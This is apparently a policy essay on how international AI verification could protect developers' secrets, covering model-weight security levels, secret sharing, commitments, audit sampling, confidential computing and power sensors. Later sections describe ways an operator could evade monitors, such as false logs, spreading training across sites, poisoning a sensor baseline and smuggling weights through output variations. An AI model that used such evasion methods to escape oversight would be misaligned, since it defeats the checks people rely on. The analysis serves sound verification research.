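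Outside experts will probably do some of the testing, since the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the past 12 months. Developers can object to an expert but cannot veto one. Experts have the same duty of professional secrecy as EU officials, and it continues after their work ends.

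When a developer faces a fine, its outside lawyers and advisers may see other companies' documents. If they take a job with that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, the regulation requires them to tell the Commission. It has no such rule for the experts who test models, although those experts may learn more valuable secrets.

In these proceedings the Commission can also reject a company's claim that information is confidential. It must give the company a week to object, and then at least another week's notice before disclosing the information. Nobody at the OPCW has this power over a government's classification.

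The Commission has so far moved cautiously. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were for information, which is much less intrusive than access to a model.

### State laws in America

American states mostly protect developers' secrets by not collecting them. Under California's SB 53, developers publish documents about their models and safety measures, but can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The public has no right to see these reports under the state's records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).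 State officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but should consider the risk of revealing trade secrets. Developers must also assess whether their own internal use of a model could cause a catastrophe. They send the state only summaries of these assessments, through a confidential channel required by the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

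New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 let developers remove trade secrets from their published safety plans, but the state's attorney general could ask for a nearly complete copy. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Neither state requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

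Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The developer hires the auditor and must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form. It may impose its own security and confidentiality rules on the auditor, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The public gets a redacted report, which must describe the nature of the redactions and explain the reasons for them as far as secrecy allows. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

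This arrangement keeps secrets away from officials who might leak them, but the state must rely on an auditor paid by the developer. An international version would be hard to accept, because a rival government would have little reason to trust an auditor chosen by the inspected country's company.

### Testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models mainly by agreement with developers. In August 2024 the American body, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not include the agreements' confidentiality terms. Both institutes have tested models, sometimes with safeguards removed, mostly on the developers' computers, so they have seldom needed to hold the weights.

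A developer that no longer trusts an institute can stop cooperating, which gives the institute a strong reason to be careful with the developer's data. But the developer can also withhold the model that would worry the testers most. A treaty that gave countries the same choice would let violators refuse inspection.

There appears to be no publicly known case in which either institute or the EU's AI Office leaked a developer's secrets. This is only mildly reassuring, because the EU's powers were four months old in early December 2026, and copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice.

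### Courts, prosecutors and a common government

People who handle developers' secrets under national law can go to prison for leaking them. An American federal employee who unlawfully discloses a trade secret faces up to a year in prison and dismissal. Britain's National Security Act 2023 sets a maximum sentence of 14 years for passing trade secrets to a foreign power. Prosecutors can use these laws without asking the employer to waive immunity, which they would have to do to prosecute an international inspector.

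Companies can also sue the EU, whose treaties make it liable for damage that its institutions and staff cause. In 1985, in *Adams v Commission*, the EU's Court of Justice ordered the Commission to cover half the losses of an informant whose identity it had failed to protect. The OPCW's rules exclude such liability.

Even the Illinois rule that companies keep full audit reports depends on courts, because keeping a report is useful mainly if a judge can later order the company to produce it. If an inspected country kept the full report on its own territory, an international body could ask for it but could not force the country to hand it over.

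A national testing institute also has an easier job because it and the developer usually want to keep secrets from the same foreign rivals. When American officials test an American model, neither they nor the developer want China to get the weights. In an international body, Chinese officials might help test American models, and American officials might help test Chinese ones.

The EU is partly an exception, since its 27 countries share a regulator and a court. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, but they accept European rules because they want European customers. The MIRI draft would put similar pressure on governments by denying AI chips to countries that stayed out, while members could keep large numbers of chips in declared, monitored facilities. That might persuade a country to admit inspectors, but it would not give the country's developers a court where they could sue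 if their secrets leaked.

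## Whether an international body could safely hold model weights

The case for letting an AI verification body hold model weights can be put as a short argument:

1. Rules like the OPCW's have protected industrial secrets well enough.
2. Model weights are industrial secrets.
3. So the same rules would protect model weights.

The first premise is based on the secrets the OPCW has handled, so the argument works only if model weights resemble those secrets. It also assumes that the confidentiality rules are the reason those secrets stayed safe.

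### What a clean record can prove

The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission appears never to have heard a case, and the best-known leaks, over Salisbury and Douma, concerned investigations of attacks rather than inspections of factories. This is some evidence that companies' secrets have been safe, though owners may not have noticed every theft. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty experts for a study of how to protect model weights. Many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

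If only one theft in ten ever became public, an organisation that had suffered five thefts would still have a 59% chance of a clean public record, and one that had suffered twenty would have a 12% chance. A clean record is therefore evidence against frequent theft but is compatible with an occasional one. The chemical industry could tolerate an occasional theft, but a single theft of model weights would be enough to defeat the purpose of protecting them.

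The OPCW has also had fairly little to steal. Flow diagrams can stay at the plant, and inspectors seldom take samples at industrial sites. The OPCW has therefore kept information confidential partly because it avoids collecting secrets, and a body that held model weights would give up that protection. Such a body would also attract more determined thieves. An intelligence service with no interest in a plant's solvent yields might spend years trying to get a leading AI model.

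### How weights differ from a flow diagram

Unlike a flow diagram, which is a set of instructions, model weights are a finished product. According to RAND, a thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure that the numbers fit into) to use them, and might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than half a cent for about 750 words. A copy works as well as the original, and the thief can pass on further copies, so recovering a stolen disk would not undo the theft.

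*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that weights can also reveal to a thief some of the techniques used to make the model.

A leaked chemical process mainly hurts its owner, but a leaked model can hurt people with no connection to the developer or the treaty. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused none of the testers' hacking or hazardous biology tasks. A developer can block such requests, or the people who make them, while a model runs on its own computers, but not when someone else runs a stolen copy. The OPCW's rules allow the government that supplied a secret to agree to relax its protection. This makes sense when the risk falls on that country's own companies,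 but other countries would also have a stake in a decision about a dangerous model.

Weights are easier to protect than a diagram in one respect, which is their size. A leading model takes up terabytes, so an inspector can't memorise it and take it to a new employer, and guards can look for large transfers. If the hardware let out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying out a one-terabyte file would take almost four months. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would interfere with normal use. That interference matters less for an inspectorate, which has no customers to serve.

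The techniques used to build models lack the protection that weights have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In that respect, they resemble the secrets of a chemical plant much more than weights do.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including phishing, bribery and armed break-ins. Experts rated how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker. RAND then worked out the defences needed against each class and used them to define five security levels, which people in the field still use.

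| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; access logs; access only to what the job requires |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of copies; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
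| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND called SL5, the highest of its five security levels for protecting model weights, "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it consulted largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the top two. Some believed that SL3 defences would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a great power's top-priority operation.

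Most of the OPCW's written rules have counterparts in the lower three security levels, SL1 to SL3. Restricting access to people who need to know and keeping access logs belong to SL1, and controlling copies belongs to SL2. The rule that a second person must approve the copying of a Highly Protected document resembles the joint authorisation in SL3. The published rules would not by themselves stop a foreign intelligence service, though the OPCW may well have stronger computer security than they require.

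### What AI developers achieve

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and identifies weight security as a common element, but outsiders have to estimate how secure the weights are. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly SL3 in 2026. Lisa Thiergart, who co-wrote MIRI's study of verification mechanisms, gave a slightly lower personal estimate in the undated talk *Security*. She estimated that most of the leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

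Not all developers have aimed to protect their models from governments. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* quotes an Anthropic standard that excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us". Anthropic planned a higher standard that would cover such attackers. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes Anthropic as the only company that said it wanted this protection, but doubts that Anthropic would achieve it in time. These descriptions probably date from 2025, and the policies may have changed since. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, SL5 was still in research and prototyping, and the developers' security teams were trying not to slow down development.

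Attackers have meanwhile become more capable. In June, Meserole told a US House committee that AI agents could find new software flaws on their own (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes (*Open-weight models*). A defence that RAND's experts thought adequate against criminals in 2024 may no longer be enough.

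There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a government stealing a leading model's weights from its developer, but the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, as it is for the OPCW. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. Meta had given its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023 when its weights appeared online, and in 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the customer had received early. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. That was less serious than copying the weights. All three incidents began with an outsider to whom the developer had given legitimate access, and an AI verification body would be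 another such outsider.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In **distillation**, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that this is often legitimate, since companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In September, however, the NSA and two other American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and said the companies had collected billions of tokens, or fragments of text, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

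If these accusations are right, a rival can get part of what it wants from a released model by paying for access, so it has less need to steal the weights. A rival can't query an unreleased model, so handing over that model's weights would expose something rivals couldn't reach before.

### Could a secretariat do better?

Rich technology companies have failed to meet this standard for protecting model weights, but an international secretariat would have an easier job in some ways. RAND notes that developers must keep their models available online, which makes them hard to isolate. A secretariat that tested a model a few times a year could keep it in a sealed room with no outside connection. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people at a developer to have access to the weights, though others thought this unrealistic. A secretariat could manage with that number. It would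 also lose less than a developer if strict security slowed its work.

Other requirements would be harder for an international body to meet than for a company. At SL5, hardware must come from the organisation itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. An inspectorate would have to buy its chips from companies in a few countries, and at least one important member would probably distrust any given supplier. The top levels may also require government vetting of staff. If American officials vetted the inspectors, China would suspect that they had chosen people who would report to Washington, and the United States would object to Chinese vetting for the same reason. RAND's list of theft methods includes getting an agent hired, which becomes easier if governments expect their citizens to receive a fair share of the jobs.

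The weights' security would also depend on which country hosted the building. RAND warns that security is much harder in a country whose intelligence services are willing to break in. A headquarters agreement could bar the host country's police from entering, but it would do little to prevent a hidden microphone or a tap on the power supply.

Giving an inspectorate a copy of the weights would raise the risk of theft even if its security were excellent, because the developer would still have its own copy. If the developer and an equally secure inspectorate each had an independent 2% chance of having their copy stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 4%, nearly double the risk with the developer's copy alone.

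The risk would be greater for American developers than for Chinese ones. American developers keep most of their best models closed and would lose a great deal if the inspectorate's security failed. *Securing AI from exfiltration* points out that most of the leading Chinese models it knows of are open-weight, so their developers would lose nothing by depositing them.

### Military secrets that governments already hand over

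The OPCW is only a partial precedent for international custody of model weights. Its members had to declare where they kept their chemical weapons, even though some had hostile neighbours. A supporter of custody could point to this, since it shows that suspicious governments will trust a shared body with military secrets if they want a treaty enough. But a thief who read the declarations would still have to get the weapons, whereas a thief who copied the weights would have the model itself.

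International bodies occasionally hold valuable materials as well as data about them. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere. Stealing the uranium would take heavy vehicles, and the guards would notice the missing cylinders. Model weights, however, can be copied, which would leave nothing missing for guards to notice.

### Dividing custody between rivals

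Another reply is that two rival governments could each hold half of the secret, which works well for storage. The developer generates a random string of ones and zeros as long as the weights file. It then compares the string with the file, position by position, and writes a second string with a one wherever they differ and a zero wherever they match. Each government receives one of the two strings. No amount of computing power can recover the weights from either string alone, but anyone with both can restore the file exactly. The United States and China would be good custodians because they are unlikely to conspire.

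But either government could then block a test by refusing to produce its half. A country whose developer was under suspicion would have reason to do so, and the arrangement would restore the right of refusal that the chemical treaty's negotiators decided against. A known mathematical method avoids this problem by splitting the file into three shares, any two of which can restore it. If the inspectorate held the third share, China could no longer block a test of a Chinese model. But the United States could then open that model by stealing the inspectorate's share and adding its own, so the security of the weights would again depend on the inspectorate.

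Dividing the file also protects it only while the model is not in use. To test the model, the inspectorate has to put the parts together in a computer's memory, where a thief could copy all of it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests using a neutral data centre, overseen by both sides, for this stage. The developer would first run its work on its own hardware, which would produce codes that identify the data without revealing them. The developer would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where the codes would show whether any data had been substituted. Programs that both sides had inspected would then report only the agreed results.

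Such a centre would rely partly on something like confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data sealed off even from the machine's owner. Harack thinks the existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models but warns that its designers did not build it to resist the great powers. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order" and want work on it to start early. Oversight by both sides would also be difficult. Each would want its engineers close to the machines to check for tampering, but RAND's SL4 bans outside devices from the area around the weights.

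### How long the secret matters

The most persuasive reply is that models become outdated quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this by finding the first public closed model to match an open-weight model's score on a combined set of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first closed model to reach its score of 337, and the leading closed model scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

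Older models also take less computing power to reproduce as techniques improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, reproducing a model after two years would take an eighth of the original computing power. A thief who waited a few months could often download an equally good model for free, so stealing a two-year-old model would mostly be a waste of effort.

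Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that it is too late to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. If so, restricting access to a model that hacks no better than a freely available one does little to prevent misuse.

The three-month estimate is much less informative about the models that a verification body would most want to examine. Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Nobody outside a developer knows how long it keeps a model private before release. If that period were six months, and an open-weight model matched the closed one three months after release, the weights would have been worth stealing for nine months.

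Closed models can also have a longer lead in a dangerous skill than an average score shows. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag in hacking at six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers train their models on public questions.

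Even three months may be long enough to do great harm, because someone with the best hacking model in the world could use it before defenders had fixed the flaws it found. The lag also depends on open-weight developers being free to train larger models. A treaty that capped training, as MIRI's draft would, could stop them from catching up, and the stolen weights of a model trained before the cap might then stay valuable for years.

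A treaty could still use the lag by letting the inspectorate copy a model only after an open-weight model had matched it, both overall and in the dangerous skills that the treaty covered. The inspectorate could then use its copy to check the developer's declarations about the model, and a theft would do little further damage. But the copy would arrive too late to help decide whether a new model was safe to release, so inspectors would have to examine new models without holding their weights.

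## Checking a model without taking custody of it

Inspectors who can't hold a new model's weights have to learn about the model without seeing the weights. Nuclear researchers have tried to solve a similar problem for warheads with **information barriers**, like the one Britain and Norway began developing in 2007. The device measures an object, analyses the measurements internally and shows only an agreed result, such as a green light for a pass.

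### The sealed box in warhead inspections

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two tests, either of which the device can apply. One checks for particular attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The other compares the object's radiation with a template recorded from a warhead known to be real. Inspectors can get such a warhead by picking one at random from deployed missiles.

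The host and the inspector must both trust the device. The host fears that it will leak design secrets, through a hidden transmitter or a malfunction, while the inspector fears that the host has built in a switch that turns on the green light for a fake. The inspector would like to take the device apart afterwards, but the host's secrets might still be in its memory.

*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) sets three requirements for a warhead test. The test must accept real warheads, reject fakes and reveal nothing secret. Meeting only some of these requirements is easy. For example, a box whose green light is always on accepts every real warhead and reveals nothing, but it also accepts every fake.

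Kütt and Glaser wrote that almost thirty years of research had produced no design that satisfied both sides. Much of the problem was that modern chips have too many parts for anyone to check. They therefore based their barrier on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose processor has only about 4,200 transistors. The processor was designed in the 1970s, and its designers could hardly have planned then to cheat in a warhead inspection. The device took two or three minutes to detect subtle differences between radiation sources.

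*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification system with no digital electronics. Its circuit has about 500 parts, each roughly a centimetre in size, which inspectors can X-ray or test one by one. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, so the pattern of arrival times depends on which isotopes an object contains. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two periods agreed in advance, so inspectors never see the full spectrum. The host also puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so inspectors can compare two objects but can't work out from the counts what either contains. In a trial, the circuit distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium from plates of depleted uranium. The researchers left open how the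 two sides would check the detector, the cables and the power supply.

An AI inspectorate can't simplify its electronics this far, because producing even one answer from a leading model requires some of the newest and most complicated chips. It can still limit what leaves the room, for instance by allowing only a pass or fail result out over a single monitored wire. That protects the developer, but the verifier still has to trust the chips that produced the answer.

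### Fixing a file without revealing it

The simplest tool for AI is a **hash commitment**. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single number in a model's weights produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the code or to make a second file with the same code. A developer can therefore give the verifier the code and keep the weights. When the developer later presents a model for testing, the verifier can recompute the code to confirm that the file is the same. If the verifier might be able to guess the contents, the developer adds a long random string to the file before computing the code, so that the verifier can't check guesses.

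Commitments would also help with the locked cabinets at chemical plants, where inspectors can't be sure that nobody has swapped a plan since the last visit. The OPCW could keep the hash of a scanned plan in The Hague without keeping the plan.

Hashing data takes little compute. Storage is the larger burden, because the operator of the data centre must keep the original data for as long as the verifier may ask about it. The verifier can check that a file is unchanged without trusting the operator's hardware, but it also needs to know that the operator committed to the data the chips actually processed.

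*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a way to ensure this for data entering and leaving a data centre. Each side supplies its own processors, and simple glass splitters copy the light signals in the cables so each side can check the other's work. The operator can see that only hashes reach the verifier. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, but nobody had tested the complete design when they published it in June 2026.

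A commitment proves only that a file has not changed since the operator committed to it, so the operator can still commit to a false log.

### Re-running part of the work

A verifier can check whether a log is true by picking entries at random and repeating the work. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a prototype that does this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The company doing the training commits to a record of every step and regularly saves the model's complete state. The auditor chooses which steps to check only after the company has finished training and sealed the record, because a cheat who knew the choice in advance could do those steps honestly and fake the rest. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, repeats the training from there and compares the results.

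The prototype caught a false entry in a random audit of a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. It also caught skipped steps in targeted checks. The researchers then tried checking suspicious-looking steps more often than others. For one kind of cheating, this method cut the audit time by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When the cheating left the reported figures looking normal, the method took 38% longer than random selection.

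Comparing results is hard because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time they repeat a calculation. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult in training systems built for speed. Xia and colleagues achieved it for 2,100 steps, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, using software set to give repeatable results. If a verifier has to accept small mismatches, someone cheating can hide small changes among them.

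Their auditor sees the model and the data, so the method does not by itself keep anything secret. To keep them secret, the re-run has to take place on a computer that both sides trust. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest using small clusters whose security is divided between the two sides. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the results. The developer controls the walls, wiring and exits, so it can see that only the agreed result leaves. If the cluster is inside the developer's data centre, the weights stay on site.

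This arrangement is safer than custody, but the weights still run on the verifier's machines and could leak through a badly guarded exit. To get matching results, the verifier may want to use the same type of chip as the developer, but that chip could have hidden flaws. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software instead would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the real one.

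### How many checks are enough

Suppose a data centre logs N computations of equal size, n of the records are false, and the verifier checks k records at random. Each check has a 1 − n/N chance of finding a true record, so the chance of catching at least one false record is about 1 − (1 − n/N)<sup>k</sup>. The following results are for a log of one million computations.

| Random checks | 10,000 false records (1%) | 1,000 false records (0.1%) | 100 false records (0.01%) |
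|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,200 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The required number of checks depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the length of the log. If 0.1% of records are false, a verifier needs about 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of catching at least one, whether the log has one million entries or one billion. For the million-entry log, those checks would repeat about 0.3% of the work. Checking training would repeat more work because the verifier must start from a saved state. If the operator saved one every ten steps, the average check would repeat five or six steps, bringing the total to nearly 2% of the work.

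Sampling suits rules about large training runs because a large run is hard to hide among honest records. Under the draft treaty from MIRI discussed earlier, 1,600 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the limit in about a week. If an operator recorded that week as ordinary work, about 1.9% of the year's records would be false, and 240 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one false record. If the operator spread the run evenly over ten sites of the same size, 240 checks at one site would have only a 37% chance, and the verifier would need 240 checks at every site to get back to 99%.

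These figures assume that every check on a false record exposes it. If a check did so only half the time, and 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have an 80% chance of exposing at least one, down from 96%. The choice of records must also be unpredictable and fair to both sides. Each side can commit to a secret random number before both reveal their numbers and combine them to choose the records, so that neither can control the choice alone.

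Sampling can't find a computation that the operator never logged.

### Chips that vouch for their software

Confidential computing, which Harack considers good enough for commercial models, protects the weights and the test questions at the same time. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip keeps the data in its memory encrypted and uses its key to sign a hash of the software it is running, a step called **attestation**. The developer and the evaluator check the signature and confirm that the chip is running the software they agreed on. They then send it the encrypted weights and questions, and the chip runs the test.

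*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports the first such test of a company's proprietary model. The model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single H100 chip. The questions, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, came from the unused reserve of a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit evaluation institute, assessed the answers. The test was meant to reveal nothing about the questions to Google or about the model's weights to AVERI. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute had used only GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of test data.

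The extra computing is modest. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, citing Nvidia. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. The bottleneck in the pilot was the time people needed to agree on contracts and review each other's code.

The design protects the data from the company that runs the computers, unless that company colludes with the chipmaker. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the computers, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. Removing all of Google's proprietary code was also too difficult, so AVERI accepted some that it couldn't inspect. The evaluators therefore had weaker protection than the design is meant to give them. Google never had to send its weights to anyone else's computers, so the pilot showed little about whether a developer would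 trust a foreign or international host with them.

Rival countries would worry more about the chips themselves, since each would distrust the other's suppliers. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security features of this kind from Intel and its competitor AMD. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

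The technology is also limited in scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as better suited to checks on a single chip than to confirming a leading developer's whole training run. The largest models need many chips even to answer questions, and Trask's team named secure clusters of chips as its next step.

### Proving a result mathematically

A developer can use a **zero-knowledge proof** to show that its model produced a reported test result without revealing anything else about the weights. It first commits to the weights, then runs the test and produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave that result. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer. It doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware, because the developer could not, in practice, produce a valid proof of a false result.

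Nuclear researchers have borrowed the idea of zero-knowledge proofs. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment with neutrons and non-electronic detectors that could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

The main obstacle for AI is that producing a proof takes far more computing than the calculation it covers. Xia and colleagues describe two systems, VeriLoRA and VFT, that prove a low-compute form of fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small add-on to the model. Another system, VeriML, reduces the computing needed by proving only randomly selected steps. Proofs are therefore more realistic for a short, precisely defined calculation than for months of training on thousands of chips.

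A proof also covers only what its designers included in it. If they left out the choice of training data, for instance, the developer could change the data and still produce a valid proof. A developer that runs the test on its own computer also normally sees the questions. Confidential computing can hide the questions too, so a verifier that wants to keep them secret may prefer it even though it requires trusting a chipmaker.

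### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine several of these methods in a proposal for overseeing AI work that uses thousands of leading chips for months. It has six layers:

1. security features built into the AI chips
2. devices that read the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure signals such as power use
4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. spying by national intelligence agencies.

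Each of the six layers is meant to verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all of them. Each layer must check that work is declared accurately and follows the rules, that declared data centres do no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres are hidden. A government that wanted to cheat would need to defeat only the weakest of these checks in each layer.

Baker and colleagues list many unsolved problems. For the first layer, engineers need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. For the second, they need to establish from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared work. For the third, they need to predict how much power the declared work should use and to detect fake training records designed to pass a partial re-run. Engineers also need to build the jointly guarded clusters and the enclosures that reveal tampering.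 The researchers expect that a state could probably get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

The last three layers could start sooner because they need little new technology. A large violation would be hard to keep quiet if many employees knew about it, and the published list of contributors to Google's Gemini models has 1,254 names. But interviews again raise the problem that people remember what they hear, so Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow agreed list. They also suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China, and on China to watch the United States. UNSCOM's history in Iraq is a warning about this, since the Americans did not share some of what they collected.

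### A test of the sensor layer

Sensors reveal much less than a copy of the weights, and there is now some evidence that they can detect forbidden training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip, recorded 23.4 hours of activity, and trained a program to recognize the permitted activities, which were answering questions and sitting idle. The program then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate day, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

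At the test's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours for one chip, 1,600 chips with a sensor each would produce about 180 false alarms an hour. A real system would have to combine signals from many chips or set a stricter threshold, which could make it slower to notice violations. The test also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, and the simulated operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector.

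The recording of permitted work was the weak point. If it omitted one kind of permitted work, the monitor could raise false alarms almost constantly, which would alert the verifier to the mistake. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss later training without the verifier noticing. A verifier can test the monitor by running known training, although Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every kind of tampering. Closely supervising the original recording would be a better safeguard, but it would require more access to the operator's machines.

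### Hidden channels and hidden computers

Even if all traffic leaving a data centre is hashed, an operator who had secretly trained a model might try to smuggle it out inside ordinary output. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips answering questions at full capacity, a one-terabyte model could be smuggled out in under three days through small, unverifiable variations in the answers. Making the answers exactly repeatable would close most of this gap, because the verifier could then detect any variation. The design also assumes that guards have found every other route out of the building, including radio signals and power lines.

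Compromised chips affect nearly every method, though in different ways. In confidential computing, they could expose both sides' secrets. In a re-run, they could give the verifier a false result, and the developer would still have to worry about leaks from the room. The danger is smaller if each side uses its own simple devices to check the other's, but the model still has to run on a complicated chip.

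None of these techniques work on a computer the verifier doesn't know about. A developer could pass every check at its declared data centre and train a forbidden model elsewhere. The verifier would need chip registers, inspections and intelligence to find the hidden site, and these reveal locations and other national secrets that cryptography can't protect.

### What people still have to decide

Neither side will want the other to design the test. The verifier will want to hide its questions so that the developer can't train the model to pass. Harack points out another reason to hide them, which is that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information. But if the questions are hidden, the developer can't tell whether they are designed to extract its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing only a pass or a fail, and letting the test program query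 the model but not read its weights at will.

A pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit of information. A thousand such results reveal at most 1,000 bits, while a one-terabyte model has eight trillion, so nobody could reconstruct the weights from the results. But a single yes or no could reveal a smaller secret, such as whether a developer had used a particular type of training data. An agreement therefore has to limit which questions the verifier may ask as well as how much it may learn from each.

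Timing can also reveal confidential information. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a series of compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. He wants inspected countries to be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. That would cover the information inspectors handle, but no rule can stop an intelligence service from drawing conclusions from other sources.

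Fixed test programs reveal the fewest secrets, but their designers must foresee every way of cheating. Human auditors can follow up on something odd, but they learn more secrets in the process. Baker and colleagues also consider AI auditors, which could investigate flexibly and then have their memory erased. The two sides would first have to agree on an AI system that neither suspected of favouring the other.

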